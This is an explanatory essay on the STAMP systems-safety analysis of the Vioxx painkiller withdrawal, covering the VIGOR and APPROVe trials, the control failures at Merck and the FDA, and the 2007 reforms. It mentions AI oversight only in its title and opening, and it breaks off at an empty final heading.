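# The STAMP analysis of Vioxx and its use as a model for AI oversight

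## What happened with Vioxx, and how does STAMP explain accidents?

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a prescription painkiller that the drug company Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, mainly to people with arthritis. Merck withdrew it after a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In *A Case Study of Vioxx Using STAMP*, Matthieu Couturier (2010), then a master's student at MIT, sought to explain how the drug had stayed on the market for five years. His supervisor, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, had devised STAMP, an accident model that traces losses to inadequate control over how a system behaves. The system includes the regulators, companies and doctors around a product as well as the product itself. Couturier's analysis deals only with drugs, but other researchers have since applied STAMP to AI, and some writers on AI policy have proposed the US Food and Drug Administration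 (FDA) as a model for regulating AI.

### From approval to withdrawal

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two related enzymes. COX-2 produces substances that cause inflammation and pain. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining and helps blood platelets clump together, so blocking it can cause ulcers and bleeding but may also reduce clots. Vioxx blocked COX-2 and largely left COX-1 alone. Its selling point was that it caused fewer stomach problems than the older drugs; nobody suggested that it relieved pain better.

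The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee in November 2004 that the safety data at approval covered about 5,000 patients on Vioxx and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. David Graham, an epidemiologist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, disagreed at the same hearing. In his *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004), he cited a Merck trial called study 090, which had found a nearly sevenfold increase in heart attack risk at a low dose. He said the trial took place before approval, but he and his co-authors later described it as a post-approval trial, so it is weak evidence that anyone knew of the risk in May 1999.

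Merck had by then begun a much larger trial, VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research), to show that the drug spared the stomach. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000) reported the results in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*. They randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, at 301 centres in 22 countries, to 50 mg of Vioxx once a day or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day, and followed them for a median of nine months. The Vioxx group had fewer ulcers, bleeding and similar events, with 2.1 per 100 patient-years against 4.5 in the naproxen group. But 0.4 percent of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, against 0.1 percent of the naproxen group.

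VIGOR had no placebo group, so nobody could tell from it whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, naproxen prevented them, or both. Kweder explained that people with rheumatoid arthritis on a placebo would have been in pain and would have left the study. Merck argued that naproxen was protective, which had some biological basis because naproxen blocks COX-1 and so acts on platelets, much as aspirin does. The trial's planners had foreseen that the older type of drug might produce fewer clots. They had also excluded anyone taking aspirin, and the 4 percent of patients who by FDA criteria should have been taking it for their hearts accounted for 38 percent of the heart attacks. Among the other patients, the heart attack rate was 0.2 percent on Vioxx and 0.1 percent on naproxen, a difference that was not statistically significant.

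Still, if Vioxx was harmless, naproxen had to be preventing about four heart attacks in five, because Bombardier and colleagues gave the relative risk of a heart attack as 0.2 for naproxen compared with Vioxx. Mukherjee and two co-authors (2001) re-examined the trial using a wider category that included strokes, unstable angina and sudden deaths, and found that the risk was 2.38 times as high with Vioxx as with naproxen. Accounts of VIGOR therefore differ, with some giving a doubling of risk for all clot-related events and others a fourfold or fivefold increase for heart attacks alone.

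The gap between fourfold and fivefold arises because the published paper included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Adding the other three raises the rate from 0.42 to 0.49 percent. Five years later, the journal's editors wrote in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the VIGOR report contained inaccurate data that cast doubt on some of its conclusions.

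Senator Charles Grassley gave the timeline in *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the record of the Senate Finance Committee's hearing. Merck completed VIGOR in March 2000 and gave the findings to the FDA in June. An advisory board met to discuss them in February 2001. The label changed on 11 April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the results. According to Kweder, the new label described the higher risk relative to naproxen and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. It also included 14 months of data from a placebo-controlled trial in Alzheimer's disease that showed no increase in risk. Graham objected that the heart attack information was outside the "Warnings" section and said the change did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

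Graham had meanwhile been looking for an answer in medical records. Beginning in 2001, he worked with Kaiser Permanente, a health plan with some six million members in California, on a study published as *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005). The researchers identified about 1.4 million members who had filled a prescription for an anti-inflammatory painkiller between 1999 and 2001. They found 8,143 cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death in this group, matched each case with up to four members of the same age, sex and region, and compared which drugs the two sets of people had been taking. This design gives odds ratios instead of event rates for each drug. The odds of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death were 1.59 times as high with Vioxx as with its main rival, celecoxib (Celebrex). They were 1.47 times as high at Vioxx doses of 25 mg a day or less,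 and 3.58 times as high at doses above that.

The high-dose figure rests on ten cases and eight controls, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.27 to 10.11. The interval for the standard dose just includes no effect. The naproxen result matters more for the dispute over VIGOR because it draws on far more people. Compared with members who had stopped taking such painkillers, naproxen users had an odds ratio of 1.14, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.30, which gives no sign that naproxen prevents heart attacks, let alone four in five of them.

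Graham presented the work at a conference in France in August 2004. A month later, a Merck trial designed to open a new market ended the sale of Vioxx. The trial, APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), tested whether the drug prevented colon polyps in 2,586 people with a history of them, who took either 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 clot-related events in the Vioxx group and 26 in the placebo group. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, another review, gives the rates as 1.5 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could no longer explain the difference.

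The gap became significant only after 18 months of treatment. Graham and his co-authors doubted that the first 18 months were safe, because a trial of this size has few early events to compare. In the Kaiser records, patients who had heart attacks on Vioxx had taken it for less than four months on average. In *Failing the Public Health*, Topol (2004) called it "happenstance" that a study of colon polyps revealed the harm.

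The board monitoring the trial's safety decided to halt it. Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September 2004, told officials the next day that it would withdraw the drug, and withdrew it worldwide on 30 September. About 20 million people had reportedly taken Vioxx, and its 2003 sales were $2.5 billion.

### How many people did it harm?

Couturier's abstract gives an estimate of 27,000 people killed in the United States. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) attributes a figure of more than 27,000 "heart attacks or deaths" to Graham. Her wording is closer to what Graham told the Senate. His report had estimated nearly 28,000 excess *cases* of heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and many of those patients survived.

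Graham called that number extremely conservative and offered a range of 88,000 to 139,000 cases, of which he thought 30 to 40 percent had probably been fatal. His group reached the higher range from an estimated 106.7 million American prescriptions, 17.6 percent of them for the high dose. They took the relative risks from Merck's own trials, five for the high dose (VIGOR) and two for the standard dose (APPROVe). A relative risk of five means four extra heart attacks for every one that would have happened anyway, and a relative risk of two means one extra. Averaged over all prescriptions, that gives

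0.176 × 4 + 0.824 × 1 ≈ 1.5

extra heart attacks for each expected one. The expected rate in studies of similar patients was 7.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 person-years, so every 1,000 years of Vioxx use would have added between 12 and 19 cases.

Both inputs are open to question. VIGOR's factor of five compares Vioxx with naproxen, so it is too high if naproxen protected the heart even a little. The expected rate also looks high compared with Kaiser's rate of about 3.5 cases per 1,000 person-years for the whole group, although Vioxx users there were older than average. The low estimate, in turn, depends on the Kaiser odds ratios, which have wide margins of error.

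Graham's fatality share gives roughly 8,000 to 11,000 deaths when applied to the low estimate of 28,000, and about 26,000 to 56,000 when applied to the high range. Couturier's figure of 27,000 deaths could therefore be about right, but only under the high range. If it was based on the low estimate, it is about three times too high.

Leveson's account contains other slips. The most important is her statement that Merck credited the protective effect to "Celebrex (the Naproxen used in the trial)", because the whole argument about VIGOR depended on which drug was in the comparison group. Celebrex is celecoxib, a different drug from a different company, and VIGOR did not test it. She dates the publication of VIGOR to May 2000, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed it on 23 November. She links the withdrawal to long-term use at high dosages, but the patients in APPROVe took the standard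 25 mg. She also says the FDA approved Arcoxia, Merck's replacement for Vioxx, in October 2004. That is probably wrong too, though the evidence is indirect. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, written after the withdrawal, lists celecoxib as the only drug of this class available in the United States.

### Safety as a control problem

Traditional accident models treat an accident as a chain of failures, in which one part breaks and sets off further events until someone is hurt. Vioxx doesn't fit this model well, because no batch was contaminated, no machine broke, and the drug relieved pain about as well as naproxen did. Leveson has long argued that safety and reliability are different properties, and in *Safety-III* (2026) gives the example of a gun that fires every time. The gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded mall, but it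 is safe only in the desert.

STAMP stands for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its basic unit is the safety constraint, a limit that the system's behaviour must stay within. Accidents happen when nobody enforces the constraint effectively. A controller is anyone or anything that can restrict what another part of the system does. The controllers and the channels that carry orders down and information back up form the safety control structure. Leveson uses "control" broadly to include laws, inspections, professional norms, company policy and self-interest.

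A household thermostat is about the simplest example of a controller, and the room is the thing it controls. Its control action is to switch the heater on or off, and its feedback is the reading from a temperature sensor. It also needs a process model, which represents the room's current temperature, the target temperature, and how heating moves the room from one to the other. Human controllers also have process models, which are their beliefs about the thing they control.

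Suppose someone mounts the thermostat on a wall that catches the afternoon sun. The sensor correctly measures warm air, the thermostat correctly leaves the heater off, and the pipes at the far end of the house freeze. Every part worked to specification, but the control action was based on a wrong process model. Leveson cites a real case of misleading feedback from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where an indicator led operators to believe that a valve had obeyed a command when it showed only that the valve had received power.

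STAMP sorts unsafe control actions, the actions or omissions that lead to a hazard, into four kinds. For a thermostat, where the hazards are frozen pipes and an overheated room, they look like this:

1. A necessary action is missing or inadequate. The heater stays off while the pipes freeze.
2. The controller takes an unsafe action. The heater comes on in a room that is already dangerously hot.
3. The right action comes too late or at the wrong time. The heater starts after the pipes have burst.
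4. The action stops too soon or goes on too long. The heater cuts out before the far end of the house is warm, or runs all night.

A label change that arrives 22 months after the data would fall under the third.

Drug safety also resembles the thermostat in that doing nothing is not a safe default. In *Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety* (2012), Leveson, Couturier and colleagues point out that not launching a missile is usually safe, whereas not prescribing a drug leaves a patient's illness untreated. A controller who blocks every doubtful drug therefore also causes losses. They list two kinds of loss to avoid, which are patients being harmed by a treatment and patients not getting the treatment they need.

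In STAMP's terms, the dispute over naproxen was about process models. Feedback from VIGOR reached the FDA and, after a delay, the medical profession. But the trial's results were consistent both with a model in which Vioxx damaged the heart and with one in which it did not, and a doctor who held the second model would keep prescribing it.

STAMP defines inadequate control broadly enough to cover nearly any loss, so the fact that its vocabulary fits the Vioxx case well is not much evidence for the method. A better test is whether analysts who use STAMP find causes and remedies that other investigators missed.

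Leveson has built two procedures on the model. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is used to investigate accidents after they happen. The analyst reconstructs the safety control structure and asks what each controller was responsible for, what it knew, what pressures it was under, and why its decisions made sense to it at the time. The aim is to explain why the structure as a whole did not prevent the loss, and Leveson rejects both blame and the search for a single root cause. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is used to identify how accidents could happen before they do. The analyst examines how each control action could become unsafe in the four ways above, then looks for the circumstances that could cause this.

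In his Vioxx work, Couturier both explained a past loss and tried to predict whether the reforms that followed would prevent the next one, so Leveson placed the case in her chapter on STPA.

The STAMP analysis of Vioxx exists in three versions. Couturier's 157-page thesis is the complete one. It contains the full description of the control structure, all the models of how pressures on it built up over time, and his own recommendations. Section 8.7 of *Engineering a Safer World* condenses this to about ten pages, with a short chronology, the main findings, and simplified diagrams of the pressures on drug recalls and on prescribing. The 2012 journal paper covers the events in less detail and the method in more. One of its seven authors, the epidemiologist Bruce Psaty, had testified at the same Senate hearing as Graham. Leveson and colleagues set out the hazards and goals, draw the control structure,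 and examine the 2007 drug safety law at greater length than the book does, but they refer readers to the thesis for the full models.

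## Who was responsible for the drug's safety, and how did their controls fail?

A STAMP analysis starts with what the system is for, and only later asks what each person or organisation did. Leveson takes the goal of the American drug system to be safe and effective drugs that improve the population's health over the long term. From the two losses, harm from a treatment and the lack of a needed one, she derives three hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss:

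1. An unsafe drug reaches the public. The label may give the wrong conditions for safe use, nobody may act when an approved drug turns out to be dangerous, or a clinical trial may put its participants at unacceptable risk.
2. People take drugs unsafely, for example in the wrong dose or combination.
3. Patients go without an effective treatment that they need, because nobody develops or approves it, because they can't afford it, or because their doctors don't prescribe it.

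Each hazard then becomes a set of requirements. The book sorts these into four groups: companies develop useful drugs, the drugs on the market are adequately safe and effective, patients get the drugs they need, and patients take them safely. Most of the Vioxx failures fall in the second group, which includes timely safety testing, correct labels, monitoring after approval, and a warning, restriction or withdrawal when a drug proves unsafe. The book also includes long-term studies after approval and an independent board to review new evidence of risk. The 2012 paper's list omits both, although Vioxx is a good reason to include them.

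### A choice between two risks

Leveson calls drug safety a risk/risk problem because a decision about a drug can cause either loss. Psaty, an epidemiologist who co-wrote the 2012 paper, gave the Senate Finance Committee the figures for Vioxx. If 1,000 patients like those in VIGOR took Vioxx for a year instead of naproxen, they would have about 24 fewer ulcers, bleeds and similar events, 8 of them serious, but 6 more heart attacks. Most people recover fully from the stomach events, but about a quarter of heart attacks are fatal.

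VIGOR's patients had fairly healthy hearts, though. In one study of people who took Vioxx after its approval, 42 percent had a history of major cardiovascular disease, and naproxen users had heart attacks at about eight times the rate of naproxen users in VIGOR. If Vioxx multiplied this higher rate by as much as it had in the trial, the 6 extra heart attacks would become nearly 50, about twice the number of stomach events avoided. This estimate is pessimistic, because VIGOR used the high dose and sicker patients may also have more stomach events to avoid. Even so, Vioxx could be a reasonable choice for some patients and a bad one for others, so a single decision to approve or withdraw it can't suit them all.

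At the top of the safety control structure, Congress controls the FDA through laws, budgets and hearings. The FDA decides which drugs companies may sell, doctors decide who gets them, and insurers influence both doctors and companies through formularies, the lists of drugs they will pay for. Information flows back up when patients tell doctors about side effects and doctors and companies report them to the FDA. Researchers and journals supply evidence to everyone. The diagram in the 2012 paper focuses on drug approval and omits the slightly different connections that operate afterwards. This is a limitation, because Vioxx harmed patients after it was approved.

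Leveson thought the control structure looked strong on paper. She describes each controller's duties in detail and its lapses more briefly. Much of the evidence for what the controllers did therefore comes from Congress and Merck's internal documents.

### Merck

Merck had to test Vioxx properly, study its long-term effects, tell doctors and the FDA promptly about new risks, and withdraw it if it was no longer safe. But the company also had a strong reason to keep selling Vioxx, because the drug brought in 11 percent of Merck's revenue in 2003.

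Psaty testified that Merck's scientists had considered a heart risk before approval. In November 1996 they hypothesised that patients on Vioxx would have more heart disease than patients on an aspirin-like drug. This anticipated the naproxen explanation, which does not imply that Vioxx is harmful. But by April 1998, he said, they also knew that Vioxx disabled one of the blood vessels' main defences against clumping platelets, which would be a reason to expect more heart attacks even compared with a placebo. So when the VIGOR results came in, Merck had two explanations and publicly backed the one that favoured its drug, perhaps sincerely. Pink Sheet's *Merck's "VIGORous" Defense Of Vioxx; Novartis, Wyeth Studies Might Help* reported that the company still held to the naproxen explanation at a press conference in New York.

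Some of Merck's unsafe control actions were omissions. The FDA recommended an animal study of heart safety in April 2000, but according to Leveson, nobody carried it out. A year later, Merck pooled two trials of Vioxx in Alzheimer's disease and found a significant increase in deaths from all causes. *Reporting bias in medical research*, citing Psaty and Kronmal's review of documents released in litigation, reports that Merck neither disclosed this analysis to the FDA nor published it promptly. These were apparently the same trials that Kweder told the Senate showed no sign of cardiovascular risk, and that the 2002 label cited as reassurance. Both accounts could be accurate, since total deaths can rise without a visible rise in heart attacks. But the FDA was then negotiating a heart warning and would surely have wanted to know that more people had died on the drug.

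*The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005) summarises more than 20,000 pages of Merck documents, including instructions to its sales force. Waxman wrote it for his fellow Democrats on a congressional committee. A month after announcing the VIGOR results, Merck gave its more than 3,000 sales representatives a pamphlet called the Cardiovascular Card. According to the card, which did not mention VIGOR, the rate of death from heart attacks and strokes was eight times lower on Vioxx than on older painkillers.

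The card's figures came from trials of pain relief that Merck had run before the drug was approved. Fewer than 300 patients in those trials had taken 50 mg of Vioxx for more than six months, and no expert panel had checked which adverse events involved the heart. The card also appears to have inflated the amount of data. It listed 3,595 person-years of treatment with Vioxx, but the abstract it cited described 3,595 patients who took the drug for an average of five and a half months, or about 1,650 person-years. An FDA reviewer told committee staff that it would be "ridiculous" to show doctors comparisons of death rates from these trials.

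In February 2001 the FDA's advisers voted that doctors should hear about VIGOR's heart findings. The next day Merck told its representatives not to bring up the study and, if a doctor asked, to say they could not discuss it because it was not in the label. But Waxman points out that FDA rules allowed representatives to discuss safety evidence from outside the label.

These are Merck's own bulletins, so there is little doubt about what it told its staff to do. The effect on prescribing is harder to know, and Waxman could not judge whether Merck was worse than its rivals because he had no comparable documents from other companies. Merck denied the charge. Heinley's letter on the company's behalf, *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (2006), does not mention the card, but it describes Merck's marketing as "balanced and accurate" and any suggestion of impropriety as "simply false".

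The lawsuits over Vioxx are limited evidence of who was responsible, because most were settled without testing the accusations in court. According to Chemistry World's *The name Vioxx has become synonymous with disaster in the pharmaceutical industry*, Merck won four of five federal trials and seven of eleven state trials. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the nearly 27,000 pending cases.

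### The FDA

Two FDA offices shared responsibility for Vioxx. The Office of New Drugs (OND) approves drugs, sets their labels, and can order a company to withdraw a drug from the market. It must also avoid needlessly delaying drugs that might help people, so it routinely faces the risk/risk problem. The Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology (OSE), still called the Office of Drug Safety in 2004, looks for harm after approval. It can recommend a withdrawal but not order one.

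The FDA knew at approval that it had little evidence on heart attacks. Its medical officer had noticed more clot-related events with Vioxx than with placebo in six-week studies, and wrote that only a larger database could settle the question. Psaty told the Senate that fewer than 400 patients had taken each of the two standard doses for a year or more. Kweder replied that the total of 5,000 patients was large for a new drug and that many had taken it for longer than international standards required. She was probably right about the standards, but they were not designed to detect a modest increase in an event as common as a heart attack.

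After VIGOR, the FDA's main control action was the label change, which came 14 months after the advisory meeting. Waxman's documents show that negotiations with Merck delayed it. In October 2001 the FDA proposed a warning that gave the fivefold difference in heart attacks and urged caution in patients at risk. Merck wanted the information in the less prominent "Precautions" section. The law required the two sides to agree, and they argued for about six months. The FDA gave way on the placement, accepted the Alzheimer's data, and dropped a graph that would have shown the risk growing with longer use. The final label described the significance of the findings as "unknown". But the FDA refused to include the data from the Cardiovascular Card.

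Kweder said the agency had pursued the change "vigorously". That may well be true, because a regulator that needs the company's consent can push hard and still end up with a weak label. *Mechanisms of regulatory capture* (Heims, 2023) found that industry influence alone could not explain slow regulatory action on Vioxx. The study addresses accusations made in Britain, so it is only indirect evidence about the FDA, but the label negotiation suggests that the FDA's limited legal powers also contributed to the delay.

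The FDA could also have sought better evidence. Leveson notes that it never ordered a trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo to find out whether the drug caused heart attacks. Kweder gave the agency some credit for APPROVe, the trial that ended the sale of Vioxx, saying that the FDA's "vigilance" had led it to require long-term studies. This is hard to reconcile with APPROVe's purpose, which was to win approval for a new use of the drug. She also said, more plausibly, that the FDA had checked whether trials already under way could assess heart risks properly.

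The FDA's most heated internal dispute was over Graham's study of Kaiser patients. In August 2004 he prepared a conference poster which concluded that doctors should not prescribe high-dose Vioxx. He told the Senate that OND's response was "explosive", that managers pressed him to change his conclusions, and that one manager in his own office recommended barring him from presenting the poster. OND's director suggested by email that Graham revise his conclusions because the FDA was not considering a warning against the high dose. Graham gave the committee emails that, according to Leveson, support his claim that superiors wanted weaker conclusions. He also testified that a senior manager called the study a "scientific rumor" at a meeting on 22 September, eight days before the withdrawal.

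Kweder replied that the FDA had set up the study itself, that the poster's results did not seem to differ from earlier findings, and that disagreement is a normal part of science. She also announced a formal procedure for handling disagreements. The night before the hearing, news reports quoted the FDA calling Graham a maverick who had not followed agency protocols. Senator Grassley responded that Graham's immediate supervisor had praised the work as "an excellent study". Graham presented his poster anyway.

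The disagreement was partly about how much evidence should trigger action. Graham said that OND treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95 percent certainty that it was not, and compared this to leaving the umbrella at home when the forecast gives an 80 percent chance of rain. The analogy is loose, because a result that just misses statistical significance does not mean there is a 90 percent chance that the drug is harmful. In Graham's own study, the confidence interval for the standard dose just included no effect, so by OND's standard he had not shown a risk at the dose most people took. FDA managers therefore had much of the feedback they needed, and a different rule for acting on it might have led to a different decision.

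### Physicians

Doctors have to weigh the risks of treating a patient against those of not treating, keep up with the evidence, follow the label, and report suspected side effects. According to Leveson and colleagues, these duties are hard to carry out because doctors have little time to read original trial data, they see sales representatives often, and some patients ask for a drug by name. Berman (2021) recounts that Merck spent more than $100 million a year advertising Vioxx directly to the public, with a campaign that promised "Everyday Victories" over pain.

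The unsafe control action was prescribing Vioxx to people for whom its risks outweighed its benefits. Waxman cites research finding that many, perhaps most, of the drug's users had a low risk of stomach problems and would have done well on older painkillers. These users took on extra heart risk for very little benefit.

A doctor who relied on the label and on Merck's representatives would have had a badly wrong process model. But a leading journal had published the VIGOR results in November 2000, and in August 2001 Mukherjee and two co-authors urged caution in prescribing this class of drugs to people at risk of heart disease. The pharmacy committee of Group Health Cooperative, a health plan where Psaty did research, decided not to add Vioxx to its formulary. A committee that reviews drugs for a whole health plan can give a trial more attention than a doctor can between appointments, so this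 is perhaps a better argument for strengthening such committees than for blaming individual doctors.

### Journals and their authors

Journals have a duty to give doctors accurate and balanced information, and researchers should take credit only for papers they contributed to significantly. In the Vioxx case, both journals and researchers depended heavily on what Merck gave them.

Nobody disputes that the published VIGOR paper left out three heart attacks, only whether Merck had a good reason for the omission. Merck said they happened after the trial had ended and so did not have to be reported. Leveson writes that the company officially told the FDA about them in October 2000. That was a month before the paper came out, so the FDA had the full count before doctors saw the incomplete one. The journal later concluded that Merck had known of additional events before publication and asked the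 authors for a correction, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck's Vioxx Conduct Receives Passing Grade In Review By Outside Firm*. Judging by that headline, the outside firm's review was more favorable to Merck.

The ADVANTAGE trial compared Vioxx with naproxen in people with osteoarthritis. Its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, later said that Merck "designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial", then wrote the first draft of the paper and sent it to him for editing. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, quotes his account and adds that the published results left out some participants' deaths. When asked about one death that people inside Merck had debated, Lisse said he had relied on the data he was given.

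The ghostwriting is well established, since the paper's first author described it. Leveson also cites Merck documents that appear to show that the marketing division started ADVANTAGE to get doctors used to prescribing Vioxx. This motive is an inference, but a plausible one. She also mentions an accusation that Merck paid publishers to create fake medical journals, but doesn't say whether anyone proved it.

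### What the gap analysis found

Couturier traced each safety requirement to the controllers responsible for it, to see whether there were any requirements that nobody had to enforce. He found no obvious gaps, since every requirement had at least one responsible controller and some had several. For example, the FDA, drug companies and doctors all had to monitor drugs for adverse events. Such overlap helps if the controllers share what they know, but a problem can go unnoticed for a long time if each relies on the others.

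A clean result of this kind is weak evidence of safety, because the method checks whether someone has a duty and not whether they can carry it out. Couturier learned more from the next step, examining whether each controller was able to do its job. Doctors lacked independent information about drugs. Merck had too much money at stake to police Vioxx without strong outside oversight. OSE had no authority to act on what it found. This last problem was known before the STAMP analysis. Graham had described it to the Senate in 2004, and Grassley had suggested an independent drug safety office at the same hearing.

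A safety system can fail even when someone is responsible for every duty, as the requirement to monitor marketed drugs for adverse events shows. Doctors are the first to see most side effects. In the Kaiser records, about 3.5 people in every 1,000 had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death each year. At that rate, a doctor with 50 patients on painkillers would expect one case about every six years. If Vioxx raised the risk by half, the doctor would expect one about every four years. Even a conscientious doctor could not notice that difference, and a heart attack in an older patient with arthritis would not look like a drug reaction.

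Even when doctors suspect a drug, they seldom report it. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* cites an estimate that voluntary reporting systems miss more than 90 percent of serious reactions, and adds that these systems are particularly poor at detecting harms that are already common, such as heart attacks.

Merck had much better data, because its trials had comparison groups. The law required it to report every adverse event it learned of, and it sent the FDA the VIGOR findings within about three months. But Leveson and colleagues point out that a duty to report harms also gives a company a reason not to look for them. Merck never ran a trial designed to find out whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. It would have had to report the results, which could have ended sales of its bestseller.

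That left the FDA to monitor the drug. Its scientists could not rely on the agency's database of voluntary reports, so they studied Kaiser's records instead, which took nearly three years. In the meantime, the label gave people a reason to stop looking for harm. When doctors raised concerns, Merck's representatives pointed to the word "unknown" on the label. Graham testified that the OND official responsible for Vioxx asked why he had studied heart attacks when the FDA had already changed the label and nothing more needed to be done. By then his group had met the requirement to monitor the drug and find harm, but his office had no power to take Vioxx off the market.

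## Why did the safeguards weaken, and did the reforms address the causes?

Every safety duty had someone responsible for it, so the division of duties could not explain why Vioxx stayed on sale for five years. Couturier instead studied the pressures on the people who had those duties. He used system dynamics, a way of modelling how feedback loops and delays change a system over time. Its diagrams use arrows to connect causes to effects. A plus sign means that more of the cause leads to more of the effect, and a minus sign means that it leads to less. Arrows that form a circle are called a loop. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when a bank account earns interest on its interest, and a balancing loop counteracts it, as a thermostat does.

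He first modelled each controller separately, then combined the results into two larger models, one for each decision that could keep Vioxx from patients. The first covers doctors' decisions about whether to prescribe the drug, and the second covers the decision by Merck or the FDA about whether to withdraw it.

### Prescriptions and recalls

In the prescribing model's reinforcing loop, more prescriptions bring the company more money, some of which pays for advertising and sales visits, which lead to more prescriptions. In the balancing loop, more prescriptions mean more patients suffer side effects, and doctors who learn of them prescribe less. In theory, the loops settle at a point where doctors prescribe the drug only when its benefits outweigh its risks.

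For Vioxx, the balancing loop was slow and weak. Its strength depends on how often doctors report side effects, how good the data are, and how easily a side effect can be linked to the drug. Heart attacks in patients taking Vioxx were hard to recognise as side effects. Leveson and colleagues add that the first data on serious harms were published only after long delays. Doctors had written millions of prescriptions by the time anyone acknowledged the first severe side effects.

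In the recall model, the earnings a company expects from its drug give it a reason to keep the drug on the market and to press the FDA not to recall it or toughen its label. If the company succeeds, expected earnings rise, and so does the incentive to resist the next warning. A large investment in development or the lack of a replacement drug can add to the pressure. A recall would also embarrass OND, the FDA office that approved the drug. Bad study results counter these pressures by exposing the company to lawsuits and giving OSE, the FDA office that monitors approved drugs, grounds to demand action. Leveson and colleagues thought these restraints had "a lot of inertia to overcome".

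The negotiation over the 2002 label fits this model well, since Merck resisted a prominent warning and got a weaker one. But one episode isn't enough to determine how strong each pressure was.

### What a delay costs

A simple calculation shows why a slow balancing loop is so dangerous. It is an illustration and not part of Couturier's models. Suppose that doctors start by writing P prescriptions a month, and that the number grows continuously at 5 percent a month until the first warning takes effect. After *t* months, the total is

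P(e^(0.05*t*) − 1) / 0.05

This comes to about 7P after 6 months and about 200P after 48 months. The 48-month delay is 8 times as long but exposes patients to about 29 times as many prescriptions. Without growth, the increase would be only 8 times.

Most of the exposure to Vioxx before its label changed happened when Merck already had the results of the VIGOR trial. Merck completed VIGOR about 10 months after the FDA approved the drug, and the label changed after about 35 months. At the same growth rate, doctors would have written 13P prescriptions by the first date and 95P by the second, so about six in seven would have come after the trial. Real sales can't keep growing like this, and by December 1999 Vioxx already had more than 40 percent of new prescriptions in its class. But even if prescriptions had been flat from the first day, about five in seven would have come after VIGOR, because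 25 of the 35 months did.

### What Congress changed

After the withdrawal, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, made 25 recommendations in *The Future of Drug Safety*. Congress put most of them into the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA). Couturier added the law's changes to his models and traced their effects, first on each controller and then through the whole system. He also looked for safety requirements that nobody could properly enforce even under the new law.

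Leveson and colleagues concluded that most of the reforms would work as intended, and they expected the most from a better information system and new legal powers. The information system would speed up the balancing loop by detecting harm sooner, although no system can detect a side effect before it occurs. The legal powers would let the FDA require further safety studies and change a label without the company's consent. The FDA could not force a label change when it negotiated the Vioxx label. More control over advertising would also weaken the reinforcing loop.

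The STAMP analysis raised more concern about how the FDA would pay for the reforms. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to help fund the agency's reviews, and at the time of Vioxx the FDA could spend the money only on approving drugs. Congress raised the fees and set aside about a tenth of them for safety after approval, including $25 million a year for active surveillance. The Institute of Medicine had wanted the money to come from general taxation. In the models, the extra funds help the FDA's Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology (OSE) do its job but also create a new reinforcing loop, because staff may come to feel that their budget depends on the companies they are monitoring. That pressure could cancel out some or all of the benefit.

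The law also gave the FDA many new tasks, such as analysing health records, checking advertisements and reviewing plans to manage drug risks. Leveson and colleagues warned that if money and staff did not increase to match, the agency would do some of these tasks badly and might find it harder to resist pressure from companies, so overall safety could even fall.

The law left OSE in its advisory role. Congress also rejected a fixed six-year term for the FDA's commissioner, which the Institute had proposed to give the agency steadier leadership. Congress did restrict the use of outside advisers with financial ties to drug companies, but the best-qualified experts often have such ties. Leveson and colleagues suggested making service on the advisory committees more rewarding so that the FDA could find enough advisers without these ties.

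Leveson and colleagues' broadest criticism was that Congress and the Institute had concentrated on the FDA. Doctors would still get much of their information from drug companies, and journals would still have to deal with ghostwritten papers. They called for more trials comparing one drug with another and for independent sources of advice for doctors. They also noted that neither the law nor the Institute's report addressed how certain the evidence must be before a drug is recalled, which was the point Graham and his managers had disagreed about.

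### How well did they test the models?

Experts from drug companies, the industry's trade association, the FDA, medicine and universities reviewed the models individually and in two group sessions. This is a useful check because people with opposing interests would probably notice if the models omitted or invented an important pressure. But the experts could agree that a pressure exists without knowing how strong it is.

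System dynamics models can run as simulations, and the team checked parts of theirs against data. They could not check the models as a whole because companies owned much of the data they needed, litigation kept some of it secret, and some had never existed. They therefore used the models qualitatively, to work out the direction of each effect but not its size.

The models imply that industry fees have opposing effects, strengthening surveillance but weakening the agency's independence. They can't show which effect is larger, so the prediction that fees "could" cancel out their own benefit is hard to prove wrong. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that many of their results are "not very surprising". Their warnings about fees, workload and OSE are more informative, and can now be compared with nearly two decades of experience.

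### What happened after 2007

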